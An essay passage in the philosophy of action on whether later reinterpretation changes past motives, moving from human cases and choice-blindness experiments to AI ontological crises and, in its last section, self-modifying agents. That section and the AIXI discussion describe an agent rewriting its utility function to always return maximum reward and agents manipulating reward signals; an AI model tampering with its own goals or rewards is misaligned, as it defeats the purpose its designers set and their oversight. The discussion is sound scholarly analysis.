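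A causal link to the original decision is also necessary. If Helen had forgotten her decision and taken her uncle a jug of H2O because a neighbour suggested it, she would be doing what she had decided to do but not carrying out her decision. But the link isn't enough. The climber's desire to be rid of the weight caused him to loosen his grip, and on Tye's view an unbroken causal chain leads from a decision about one liquid to the delivery of another.

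Helen's acceptance of the plan does not make up for what is missing. In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), Bratman argued that planning agents see what they do now as part of activities that began earlier and will continue. Helen sees her walk up the hill this way, which helps make the walk something she is doing and not merely something an old state of her brain is making happen. But she accepts the plan as hers because she believes she is doing what she decided to do, and that belief does not make it true. If someone told her about the switch, she could decide to go on bringing her uncle XYZ. That would be a new commitment, and her decision on Earth would still have been about H2O.

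So a plan seems to need a causal link and enough sameness of content to survive, while acceptance matters mainly to whether the agent carries on once she learns that the content has shifted. How much sameness it needs depends on the plan's purpose. Helen wanted to bring water so that her uncle wouldn't go thirsty, and XYZ quenches thirst as well as H2O does. So her wider plan to keep him from going thirsty survived the switch and she carried it out, even if her narrower plan to bring him water failed or changed. If he had been a chemist who needed H2O for an experiment, she would have failed both to bring him water and to help with the experiment.

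## The person who reinterprets a past choice

Helen doesn't know that her thoughts have changed, but Joan knows that she no longer sees her promise as a small kindness. Suppose Joan now decides that she promised because she was afraid to leave home, and not at all for her father's sake. She may have discovered something that was true all along, or she may be telling herself a story that suits her present mood. Some philosophers think it is also possible that, by coming to see her choice this way, Joan helps to make fear the reason she made it.

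### New descriptions of an old act

Some things become true of an act only after it is over. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Arthur Danto drew attention to "narrative sentences", which describe an event by reference to a later one. Ahlskog (2023), in *Pre-Narrativist Philosophy of History*, gives the classic example, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Danto imagined a chronicler who writes down everything that happens, including what people think, at the moment it happens. Even this chronicler could not have written that sentence in 1618. Similarly, an investigator who knew everything about the world up to the day of Joan's promise could not have reported that it would keep her in the valley, because that became true only through the thirty years she stayed.

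Such truths don't change the earlier event. As Ahlskog points out, a scientist can also say that the retreat of the glaciers since 1850 was the beginning of global warming, but this later description doesn't change what happened to the ice in 1850. Joan's discovery that the promise kept her at home is likewise no evidence of why she made it.

In *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), his study of multiple personality and memory, Ian Hacking made the bolder claim that past actions are to some extent indeterminate until people describe them in new ways. He began with Anscombe's point that people act intentionally only under certain descriptions. If nobody yet has the concept that a description requires, nobody can intend to do what it describes, but later generations acquire new concepts and use them to describe old acts. Hacking discussed the explorer Alexander Mackenzie, who in 1812, in his late forties,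 married a girl of fourteen. He thought there might be no definite answer to whether we should call this child abuse.

We can accept that new concepts make new descriptions of an action available without accepting that they change anyone's reasons. Suppose Joan reads about "emotional blackmail", a phrase her father never heard. He can't have set out to commit something he had no concept of under that name, but he may have meant to make her feel too guilty to refuse. If he did, the phrase fits what he was already doing. If he didn't, applying it to him now doesn't give him that intention. Similarly, "alerting the prowler" describes something Davidson did, though he had no reason to do it.

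Jean-Paul Sartre gave the present an even larger role. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he considered someone who went through a religious crisis at fifteen, which might have been an accident of puberty or the first sign of a conversion. Sartre held that the person himself decides which it was, by converting or not converting when he is older. Nobody can undo a childhood case of whooping cough, but Sartre thought the meaning of such facts depends on what the person is now trying to do with his life. So far this goes little further than Danto, since "the first sign of a conversion" describes the crisis by means of a later event. But Sartre also held that a past reason has no influence on someone unless he adopts it again. He described a gambler who sincerely resolved never to play again and who finds, at the gaming table, that yesterday's resolution won't stop him unless he makes it afresh.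 This is a plausible account of how much a past reason weighs with someone today, but nothing the gambler does at the table seems to affect what moved him to make his resolution yesterday.

### Altshuler's argument

Altshuler's *Free Will, Narrative, and Retroactive Self-Constitution* gives the most direct defence of the idea that past motives can change. Altshuler starts from John Martin Fischer's view that acting freely matters because it lets us shape our lives as stories. On this view, someone who succeeds after years of failure by learning from her failures has a better life than someone who succeeds after the same years by luck, because her success gives her failures a point. Fischer took the idea from David Velleman, who holds that a story leads its audience through a series of emotions to a settled feeling about the whole. In an example from Aristotle, a statue of a murdered man,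 Mitys, falls on his killer, and the two events make a story even though the murder didn't cause the fall.

Fischer and Velleman both think that later events can change how we ought to feel about the past. Altshuler thinks they don't go far enough. He first argues that narrative is part of practical reasoning itself, whereas Velleman treats it as an optional extra. For Velleman, a man who pours money into a failing family business is irrational given his economic aims, though his persistence may make emotional sense as part of a story. Altshuler imagines a culture that values striving far above earthly reward, where selling the business would be irrational. Velleman could reply that people in that culture just have different motives. Altshuler agrees, but says those motives come from the stories they grew up with.

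Altshuler concedes that this step isn't enough, because it shows that a new narrative can change what a person does next and how she judges what she did before, but not that it can change what moved her at the time. So he also claims that motives are "metaphysically indeterminate". He doubts that people's urges and sensations come already sorted into malice, revenge or charity. A brain scan would show patterns of activity, not motives. We identify a motive by asking what would make the action intelligible, and we rely on a narrative to answer that. A change in the narrative can therefore change the correct account of the motive, even though every physical fact about the past remains the same.

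One of Altshuler's examples comes from Augustine's *Confessions*. A boy steals pears for fun, and years later, after his conversion, he sees the theft as a flight from the goodness of God. In another example, Ivan fights duels to defend his honour until he meets the widow of a man he has killed. He begins to see himself as she does, and comes to regard his quest for honour as an excuse to kill without guilt. In a third, Nina, who despises the poor, starts giving them money to see whether they can improve their lives. She grows interested in them, takes up charity in earnest, and ends up believing that she always longed to help. Altshuler says that Ivan and Nina have reconfigured their past motives and not merely changed their opinion of them.

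### Whether the motive changes

The obvious objection is that each of these people was either wrong then or is wrong now. Altshuler replies that this assumes the real motive can be fixed apart from any narrative. But even if we can't identify a motive without a narrative, it doesn't follow that the narrative makes the motive what it is. We need a theory of light to detect helium in a distant star, but the helium is there whether or not we have the theory. Temporal externalists face a similar complaint when they say that later use settles what an earlier speaker meant.

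Suppose, though, that narratives do help constitute motives. Ivan already had a narrative on the morning of his first duel. He had grown up with the code of honour and believed in it, and it made sense of what he was doing. If a narrative makes a motive determinate, his was already determinate then. Altshuler needs to explain why the later narrative should overrule the earlier one, and what happens if Ivan loses his new faith at seventy and goes back to the code. If instead both narratives are acceptable, each from its own point of view, then Ivan has two descriptions of the same unchanged past.

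Nina's case is harder to defend because Altshuler says that she had no charitable motive and wanted only to know whether people who had ruined their lives could improve them. Her later belief that she always longed to help is therefore false. A better case for him would involve an early motive that was mixed or unformed. Perhaps Nina felt something between curiosity and pity, and no fact made it one or the other. Her later life might then make it natural to call the feeling the beginning of her compassion. But someone who knew all about her at the time could have said that it was partly curiosity, partly pity and not yet definitely either, and that report would still be correct after she became a philanthropist.

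We can also apply Davidson's question of which reason a person acted on. Would Ivan have challenged a man who insulted him if an apology would have restored his honour without bloodshed? Would he have picked fights where honour wasn't at stake? The widow's tears years later don't change what the answers were on the day of the duel. Augustine argued in the same way when he recalled that he had better pears at home, that he and his friends threw most of the stolen ones to the pigs, and that he would not have stolen them alone. He was using evidence about that night to correct his earlier misunderstanding of his motive.

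Altshuler holds that a narrative must fit the existing facts, including facts about the brain, and he says that nobody reaches back in time to rewire synapses. Several good accounts of why someone acted may well fit those facts, but these limits make his "retroactive self-constitution" much less dramatic than it sounds. The idea also helps little with free will, since Ivan's new understanding can free him to act differently next time whether or not it changes why he fought before.

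The agent's original view also matters because, Ahlskog argues, any later redescription of an action depends on first understanding it as the agent did. He cites R. G. Collingwood's example of a man who finds it hard to cross the mountains because he is afraid of the devils in them. A historian who insists that there are no devils is right about the mountains but can't explain the man's fear. Ahlskog is writing about historians, but people looking back on their own lives are in much the same position. If Ivan can now see honour only as an excuse, he may no longer be able to explain why he felt he had to fight.

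### Attitudes that depend on how we see them

The case that self-interpretation shapes the mind is much stronger for the present than for the past. Charles Taylor argued in "Self-Interpreting Animals" (1977) and related essays that our feelings depend partly on how we understand them, and that a new account of one's own motives can be inseparable from a change in them. If Joan comes to see her resentment of the orchard as grief for her father, her feeling may soften, and she may stop wanting to sell the land and start wanting to talk about him.

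If seeing my envy as a concern for fairness helps to make it one, self-deception seems to be an easy way to improve my character. But Taylor held that an interpretation can shape a feeling and still be wrong about it, in which case it distorts the feeling. Someone who insists that his envy is a concern for fairness may change it, but only into a confused and self-righteous sort of envy.

Richard Moran proposed a different safeguard in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He agreed that people have a say in their own attitudes, but thought they exercise it by deliberating rather than by describing themselves. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky rather than into my mind, and I settle what I believe by deciding whether it will rain. A patient may accept her analyst's view that she feels betrayed by her family while seeing no reason to think that anyone betrayed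 her. She then knows about the feeling only as she might know about someone else's. For Moran, this is very different from concluding that her family did betray her. On this account, I can't turn envy into a concern for fairness by renaming it. I have to be moved by considerations of fairness, including those that count against me.

Moran's account also explains why this authority doesn't extend to the past. Joan can ask whether her father's wishes are a good reason to go on pruning, and her answer may settle why she prunes this winter. But she can't settle why she made the promise by asking whether his wishes would have been a good reason to make it. She needs evidence for that, and other people may have better evidence than she does. Her brother, for example, may remember her turning down a job in the city a month before their father mentioned the orchard.

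Altshuler doubts that anyone could deliberately rewrite past malice as charity, because setting out to do it would mean admitting that the motive wasn't charitable. That rules out deliberate self-deception, but people usually drift into a flattering account and sincerely believe it, as Nina did.

### The swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that gave people a false account of their own choices. The experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials he then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had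 five, and some had as long as they liked.

In 354 trials with a swap, people noticed it immediately only 13 per cent of the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. People caught the swap no more often when the two faces were dissimilar, but they caught it more often when they had unlimited time. Most people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the substituted face had. *Scientific American* describes a man who said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. When the researchers described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the swap.

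Johansson and colleagues named this effect "choice blindness" and have since applied the method well beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched samples of jam and tea that shoppers had just chosen between, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* applied the method to investments and pensions, and other researchers have used it with eyewitness testimony and with objects that people chose by touch. The basic finding is therefore fairly secure, although much of the work comes from the group at Lund University that invented the method.

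It is less clear what the experiment shows. Some suspect that people notice the swap and are too polite to mention it. The Lund group responded by measuring pupils. People's pupils widened when they reported a swap, but when they reported nothing, their pupils behaved as they did after an ordinary choice. Johansson and colleagues accept that more people would have detected the swaps if asked directly in every trial, and that most would have seen them immediately if told to watch for them. They reply that in ordinary life nobody has a reason to check whether the thing in their hand is the thing they chose. This is fair, but it means that the experiment measures how closely people monitor a trivial choice when they trust the person in front of them.

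Johansson, Hall and colleagues present their work as a continuation of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they complain that the article is famous but that no experimental research programme continues its work. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. They explained their choice by the quality of the knit, and almost all denied that position had affected it. In one way, this is better evidence that people miss the causes of their own choices than the swapped photographs are, because Nisbett and Wilson knew one real cause and the shoppers left it out. With the photographs, nobody knows why a person preferred the face he chose. The researchers know only that his explanation for choosing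 the other face can't be true, because he didn't choose it.

In a few explanations, people still seemed to give their original reason. One person said she had picked a face because it was smiling, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. She had rejected that woman's face, and her answer fitted the one she had chosen.

### What people prefer afterwards

Accepting a false account of a choice may affect the next choice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with forty people and then showed them all the pairs again. People picked the face they had first chosen in 93.3 per cent of cases after an ordinary trial, 56.6 per cent after a swap, and 43.8 per cent after a swap they hadn't noticed. They also gave the initially rejected faces higher ratings when they saw the photographs one at a time at the end.

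The researchers ran a second experiment, with another forty people, to check whether people had simply come to like a face because they had looked at it for longer. Half went through the card trick as before. The other half held either the chosen or the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing which it was. Those who held the rejected face stuck to their first choice 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent after a swap. The difference was only just statistically significant, and holding the rejected face may have had a small effect of its own. Still, the result suggests that people's preferences changed mainly because they believed they had chosen the face.

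The design also avoids a flaw in older research on how choices affect preferences. In those experiments, people rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. The chosen item's rating usually rose. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern appears even when people choose after both ratings, so that the choice can't have influenced either one. The choice may reveal a preference that the first rating measured badly. With the card trick, the researchers control which face the person believes he chose, so his belief can't just reflect what he already preferred.

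Johansson and colleagues think their results are awkward for anyone who believes people have stable "true" preferences. Their participants were very consistent when nobody tricked them, which would be strange if, as a critic might say, they never preferred either face. A weak preference would explain both findings. It could be strong enough for someone to make the same choice twice, but still give way when he finds the other photograph in his hand and hears himself praising it. The researchers favour the theory that people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as they learn about other people's.

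Politics is a harder test, because people are expected to care about it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people mark on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve statements on Swedish policy, such as a proposal to put schools back under national control. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants just read out each answer and said what it meant, while the others also had to defend it. Anyone who objected could change the answer. Participants let 51.6 per cent of the altered answers stand.

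Everyone answered the same questions again a few minutes later and about a week later. On questions where people had accepted an altered position, 41 per cent of their answers after a week were on the opposite side from the original, compared with 12 per cent where the tablet had changed nothing. When the same researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people, the figures were 47 and 17 per cent.

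These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the false answers, because people chose which ones to accept. They tended to correct answers about the opinions they held most confidently, so the opinions they left uncorrected may have been less settled to begin with. A safer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those people corrected, because the tablet chose which answers to alter at random. By that measure, the effect was real but modest. After a week, opinions had moved about 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and about 7 in the second. In an earlier study using faces, Taya and colleagues found a shift soon after the swap but none a week later.

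Strandberg and colleagues also report that making up arguments for an altered answer increased the shift. When people accepted an altered answer, those who had defended it moved roughly 10 points further in the next few minutes than those who had only read it out. But people who had to defend their answers also corrected them slightly more often, and across all the altered answers, defending them made no significant difference to the shift. Among people who accepted the altered answer, those who talked for longer did not shift further. It is therefore plausible that people argue themselves into a new attitude, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the false answers had some effect.

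### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Scientific American* concludes from the photographs that we can use hindsight "to determine our own motives". "Determine" could mean discovering what a motive was or making it what it was, and the experiments support neither reading. The man who praised the earrings hadn't chosen that face, so there was no motive for him to discover or for his story to alter. Similarly, when someone opposes national control of schools on the first day and supports it a week later, her new attitude doesn't change her earlier one, and the tablet's record of her first answer is still correct.

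Altshuler could accept all this, because he requires a narrative to fit the facts, and a story about choosing a photograph that the person didn't choose doesn't fit them. It is hard to see how any experiment could refute him, since he thinks a motive can change while every physical fact about the past stays the same. But the experiments do make it harder to rely on how a narrative seems to the person who gives it. The explanations of the swapped photographs were sincere and made sense of the supposed choice, and neither the speakers nor the raters could tell them from explanations of real choices. A language model can likewise invent an explanation for a word that researchers placed in its reply. If Joan's new account of her promise feels right and makes sense of her life, that is some evidence for it, but people can have the same feeling about a choice they never made.

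A mistaken account of a past choice can still give someone a reason from then on. Suppose Joan's children persuade her that she made the promise because she loved the trees, when in fact she had hardly noticed them at twenty-five. Believing that she has always loved them, she looks at them more closely, learns the names of the old varieties, and one January prunes them because she can't bear to see them neglected. Love of the trees is then her reason for pruning, even though it was never her reason for making the promise.

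## The robot whose map of the world turns out wrong

Joan can be badly mistaken about why she promised to look after the orchard, but she knows what an orchard is. An agent can be more deeply mistaken, and may discover that the world doesn't contain the things its goal seemed to be about.

Peter de Blanc described this problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology here is the set of states and things it uses to model the world. Its utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Programmers who write a utility function by hand have to use an ontology they understand. If the agent then learns enough to replace that ontology, the function may not assign a number to anything in the new one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it has a goal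 it can apply.

In his first example, programmers teach an agent classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the goal is ultimately about atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new ontology may not include them. It is no longer obvious which states of the world the agent should prefer.

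Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, compares such an agent to a devout Christian who helps the poor because of the Bible and then loses her faith. She may go on helping them for the common good. She has lost only her motivating reason, and her goal still makes sense because there are still poor people to help. If her goal had been to do God's will, she would be in much the same position as the agent.

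### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried a solution on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function assigns 1 to the rightmost cell and 0 to the others. The robot then learns that the corridor has five cells.

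Most people would say the robot should now go to the fifth cell. De Blanc allows, as a stretch, that it might stop at the fourth, since the corridor is longer than it expected. In the old model the fourth cell was also the last cell, so the programmers didn't need to say which they meant.

His method keeps the old utility function, U, and adds a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The robot gives each new state x the utility of the corresponding old state, U(φ(x)). If a new state corresponds partly to several old ones, φ gives a probability for each, and the new utility is the average of their old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

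De Blanc wants the map that comes closest to making the two models interchangeable, so he looks for φ together with a second map from old states to new ones. Suppose the robot wants to predict what will happen if it moves right from a certain new cell. It could translate that cell into the old model, make the move there and translate the result back. With a good pair of maps, this prediction will be close to the new model's own, for every cell and both moves. The same should hold when the new model stands in for the old one, and each model should predict what the sensor shows in the other. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

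His program searched for this pair by hill-climbing, which means starting from random numbers and making small changes for as long as they improve the total. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
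| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new cell corresponds to the old ones (the third adds up to 0.999 because of rounding). The new ends match the old ends, and the new middle cell is split almost evenly between the two old middle cells. Only the old right-hand cell had any value, so the bottom row gives the new utilities. The fifth cell, at the new right-hand end, has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, so the robot goes to the fifth cell.

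De Blanc adds that a robot can translate its position into the other model and back with little loss. His figures support this for the four old cells but not for the new middle cell. If a robot in the middle cell translates its position into the old model and back, its probability of getting the right answer is only 0.276, and it is more likely to place itself in the second or fourth cell.

### A goal that leaves out the middle cell

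The right-hand end is an easy goal to translate because it has an obvious counterpart. De Blanc's matrix can also be applied to a harder goal. He did not do this himself, so the calculations below are mine. Suppose the robot's goal had been the second old cell, so that U was 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The second row of the matrix then gives the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0.

The figure of 0.503 measures how closely the middle cell's place in the new model resembles the second cell's place in the old one, and it becomes a value only because de Blanc chose to average. (The corridor is symmetrical, so the extra 0.003 is presumably a by-product of the search.) The programmers never considered a middle cell, and their utility function did not assign it a value, so the figure does not show that the middle cell is about half as good as the second. It doesn't measure doubt about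 a hidden fact either, because the robot now knows exactly how the corridor works, and exploring it further would not show whether the middle cell counts.

The number still affects what the robot does. The robot can stand still only by pushing against an end, so to be in the second cell as often as possible, it has to keep stepping out and back. In the old model, it spends half its time there whether it steps left or right. With the new utilities, it averages a utility of 0.5 per move if it steps left and about 0.75 if it steps right. So it will move back and forth between the second and third cells because of a preference that nobody gave it.

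Under a historical theory of content, the middle cell's value would instead depend on where the robot actually was when it took itself to be in the second cell. If it always started from the left end, one step took it to the second cell in the new model. Its goal was then plausibly about that cell alone, and the middle cell should get 0. But if it sometimes started from the right end, two steps took it to the middle cell, which it also counted as the second. In that case its goal was partly about each cell, as Edwin's word "ave" was partly about birds and partly about flying things on Field's account. De Blanc's map would be the same either way because it depends only on the two models.

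An investigator who knew all about the robot and the corridor beforehand could have corrected the robot by telling it that the right-hand end was one cell further away than it thought. She could not have told it that the middle cell was worth 0.503, because this became true only when the robot adopted de Blanc's map. So the robot's goal has changed, even though the robot never decided to change it.

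### What the map depends on

De Blanc meant the map to depend on structure alone. He required that the labels on the states make no difference, and that two models with exactly the same structure match up exactly. This makes his method a kind of structural theory of what the robot's goal is about, and such theories have trouble with duplicates. If the robot learns of an identical corridor upstairs, which it has never visited, nothing in the structure of the new model favours one corridor over the other, so the right-hand end upstairs should be worth as much as the one downstairs. But Joan's father would not have accepted that she could keep her promise by looking after a perfect replica in the next county instead of the orchard itself.

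The result can also depend on chance. De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, although a very different pair might be better. A robot that settled on one of these could have ended up with a different goal if its search had started from different random numbers. Taking the best of ten runs makes this less likely, but de Blanc doesn't say how much the other results differed.

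Another problem is that de Blanc's criterion always selects a pair of maps, however bad the old model was, because some pair always has the lowest total. De Blanc expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality, but people can have goals that rest on a complete mistake. Pärnpuu gives the example of someone who wants to find their sister but has no sister. The criterion would pick whatever in the new model was most like a sister, when the sensible conclusion is that there is nobody to find.

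De Blanc also acknowledged that the method is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the robot's moves and sensors stay the same, and requires too much computation for large models. He hoped that it would start a discussion. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer when the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc fixes the order by always treating a model's own prediction as the true distribution and the roundabout prediction as the approximation. But he doesn't argue that this measure is better than others, and a different one might give the middle cell a different value.

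### Agents that keep their old terms

Another objection is that some agents could never have an ontological crisis. If an agent's beliefs and goal share one ontology that it cannot replace, it has to fit whatever it learns into that ontology. The robot might go on believing in four cells and explain unexpected results by assuming that its wheels sometimes slip, so its goal would always be defined.

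This is correct, but it doesn't help the people who built the robot to reach a certain place and now have a robot with a false picture of where it is. Pärnpuu reports a more extreme case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety. A machine whose goal is to make diamonds models everything as atoms, then finds evidence of smaller particles. It may conclude that this evidence is an illusion and the world it sees isn't real, and so try to make diamonds in other possible worlds instead.

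Perhaps an agent could use any model for prediction but judge the results only in its original terms. It would then have to translate its predictions into those terms, which is what φ was supposed to do.

De Blanc also considered stating the goal in terms of percepts, the inputs an agent receives, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind: it tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc was dissatisfied with this because programmers care about what happens in the world, and a reward is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

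Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI so that it can value whole histories of actions and percepts, which allows for many more goals than adding up rewards. But two worlds that would give the agent the same history must still get the same value. Some of the agent's hypotheses also predict only the beginning of a history. Wyeth and Hutter have to decide whether this means that the agent might die where the prediction stops or only that the rest is unknown, and the choice affects how the agent should value its options.

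### The quantity the goal was always about

On a causal theory of reference, the temperature goal was always about the real quantity that the programmers had been measuring with thermometers, whatever it turned out to be, so the goal doesn't depend on the classical theory of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, it corrects its beliefs about temperature and keeps the same goal. This view fits Yudkowsky's version of the problem, as Pärnpuu reports it, which is how an agent can keep pursuing the same external facts while its way of representing them changes.

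This seems to be the right account of what the programmers wanted, provided that the quantity is real, unlike the sister. But the agent still has to find temperature in its new model, and it can't do that just by knowing that the goal refers to something real. The programmers may be unable to read a model that the agent has learned for itself. They also can't rely on asking the agent, because Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers.

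A theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) helps to explain why temperature, at least, should be possible to find. It concerns two models that make the same predictions about what we can observe but explain them by different hidden variables, and it gives two conditions that guarantee that a concept in one model is a function of the concepts in the other. Temperature meets both conditions in a gas that has settled to an even temperature. We can estimate it very well from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about a distant chunk from the details of this one. Any other model that fully explains how the chunks are related must then contain enough information to work out the temperature, at least approximately, because its hidden variables have to account for whatever the chunks have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also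 prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this.

If quantum physics agrees with classical physics about the relevant measurements, the agent can in principle recover its old goal. But in the corridor, the two models disagree about what the robot will observe. The old model predicts that three steps from the left end will bring it to the right end, and the new model predicts that they won't, so the theorem doesn't apply to the corridor as a whole. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that concepts of this kind don't always exist.

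Pärnpuu reaches a similar view of temperature from the philosophy of science. He argues that ontological crises include several problems, some harder than others. An agent can solve the easiest with a "bridge law" that connects a category in one theory to a category in another, as the molecular theory of heat does. Following Paul Feyerabend, he thinks that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass have no such logical connection, so an agent with a goal about mass would need some understanding of both theories. This may overstate the problem, because the two theories give almost the same results at everyday speeds, and the difference would rarely matter to a robot told to load a ton of gravel.

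### What a new possibility is worth

Even an agent that can translate all its old concepts may not know how to value distinctions it has never made. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits them both. London and Mohseni model this as splitting an option into finer ones. They require the value someone now gives an option to equal the value she expects it to have after she has thought it through. The values she arrives at may be higher or lower, so the old value doesn't determine the new ones.

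This describes people well, but it is hard to apply to the robot. The middle cell overlaps two old cells, so it isn't a finer version of either. The arborist also had an interest in seeds before she thought of dividing the orange that way, whereas the robot has no interests beyond its utility function. Its programmers may have further interests, and they would be better placed to say what the middle cell is worth.

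Economists who study agents that become aware of new possibilities have often assumed that part of the agent's preferences stays fixed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that a key axiom in this work is that attitudes to risk do not change as awareness grows. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who suspects that her causal model is incomplete and assigns a value in advance to outcomes she can't yet describe. She judges an action by a weighted average of this value and the value she expects under her present model. A robot that judged actions this way could be suitably cautious in an unexplored corridor, but it would still have to decide what the middle cell was worth after finding it.

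De Blanc treats the robot's model and its goal as separate. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes instead that goals help shape how an agent divides its experience into states, by separating what matters to the goal from what doesn't. A robot that cared only about reaching the right-hand end might never have distinguished the cells leading up to it, because it should do the same thing in all of them. In that case, discovering a fifth cell would not cause a problem for its goal.

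Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest a test that doesn't require matching states. They distinguish a goal's form from its meaning, which they take to be the order in which it ranks policies, or ways of acting. A driver planning a route can leave bike paths out of her mental map because they don't affect which route is best. By this standard, the goal of reaching the right-hand end keeps its meaning when the robot discovers the fifth cell, since moving right is still the best policy. De Blanc's translation does change the meaning of the goal of being in the second cell, because stepping out to the left used to be as good as stepping out to the right and is now worse.

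This is a useful test of a translation, but it can't always provide one. The driver could in principle compare all the routes on the full map, whereas the robot has no values for the five-cell corridor until someone supplies them. Preserving the old rankings doesn't settle the middle cell's value either. The middle cell must be worth 0, like the first, if stepping left and stepping right from the second cell are to remain equally good. But two steps from the right end used to take the robot to its goal and now take it to the middle cell, so the middle cell must be worth 1 if that routine is to be as good as before.

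## The agent that rewrites its own goals

De Blanc's robot acquired a preference about the middle cell that neither it nor its programmers had chosen. An agent that can edit its own program could change its goal deliberately. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function returns the latest reward. The agent then finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing this function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible utility, whether it wins or loses.

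Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates its future. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function and assumes it will keep choosing actions as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but accounts for how its modified self would behave.

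All three add up the utility of future steps, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. No step can be worth more than 1, so the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues give no figures for the chess agent, so suppose that γ is 0.9, which makes the highest total 10, and that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per move when it plays well and 0.1 when it moves at random. If it keeps its goal, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it makes one more good move and types the command in the same turn, it will no longer care what it plays, so we can assume it moves at random from then on. That future is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 by its original function.

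| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then score every step as 1. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well either way, so it has no reason to avoid the command and may type it by accident. Only the realistic agent sees that its later self would stop trying to win. People often reason like the realistic agent. If someone offered Joan a pill that would make her feel she had kept her promise whatever happened to the trees, she would probably refuse it, because she wants the trees looked after.

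Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will modify itself only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. In every situation it reaches, the modified agent's choice will be as good by that function as the original agent's would have been. It may still rewrite its code to run faster, for example.

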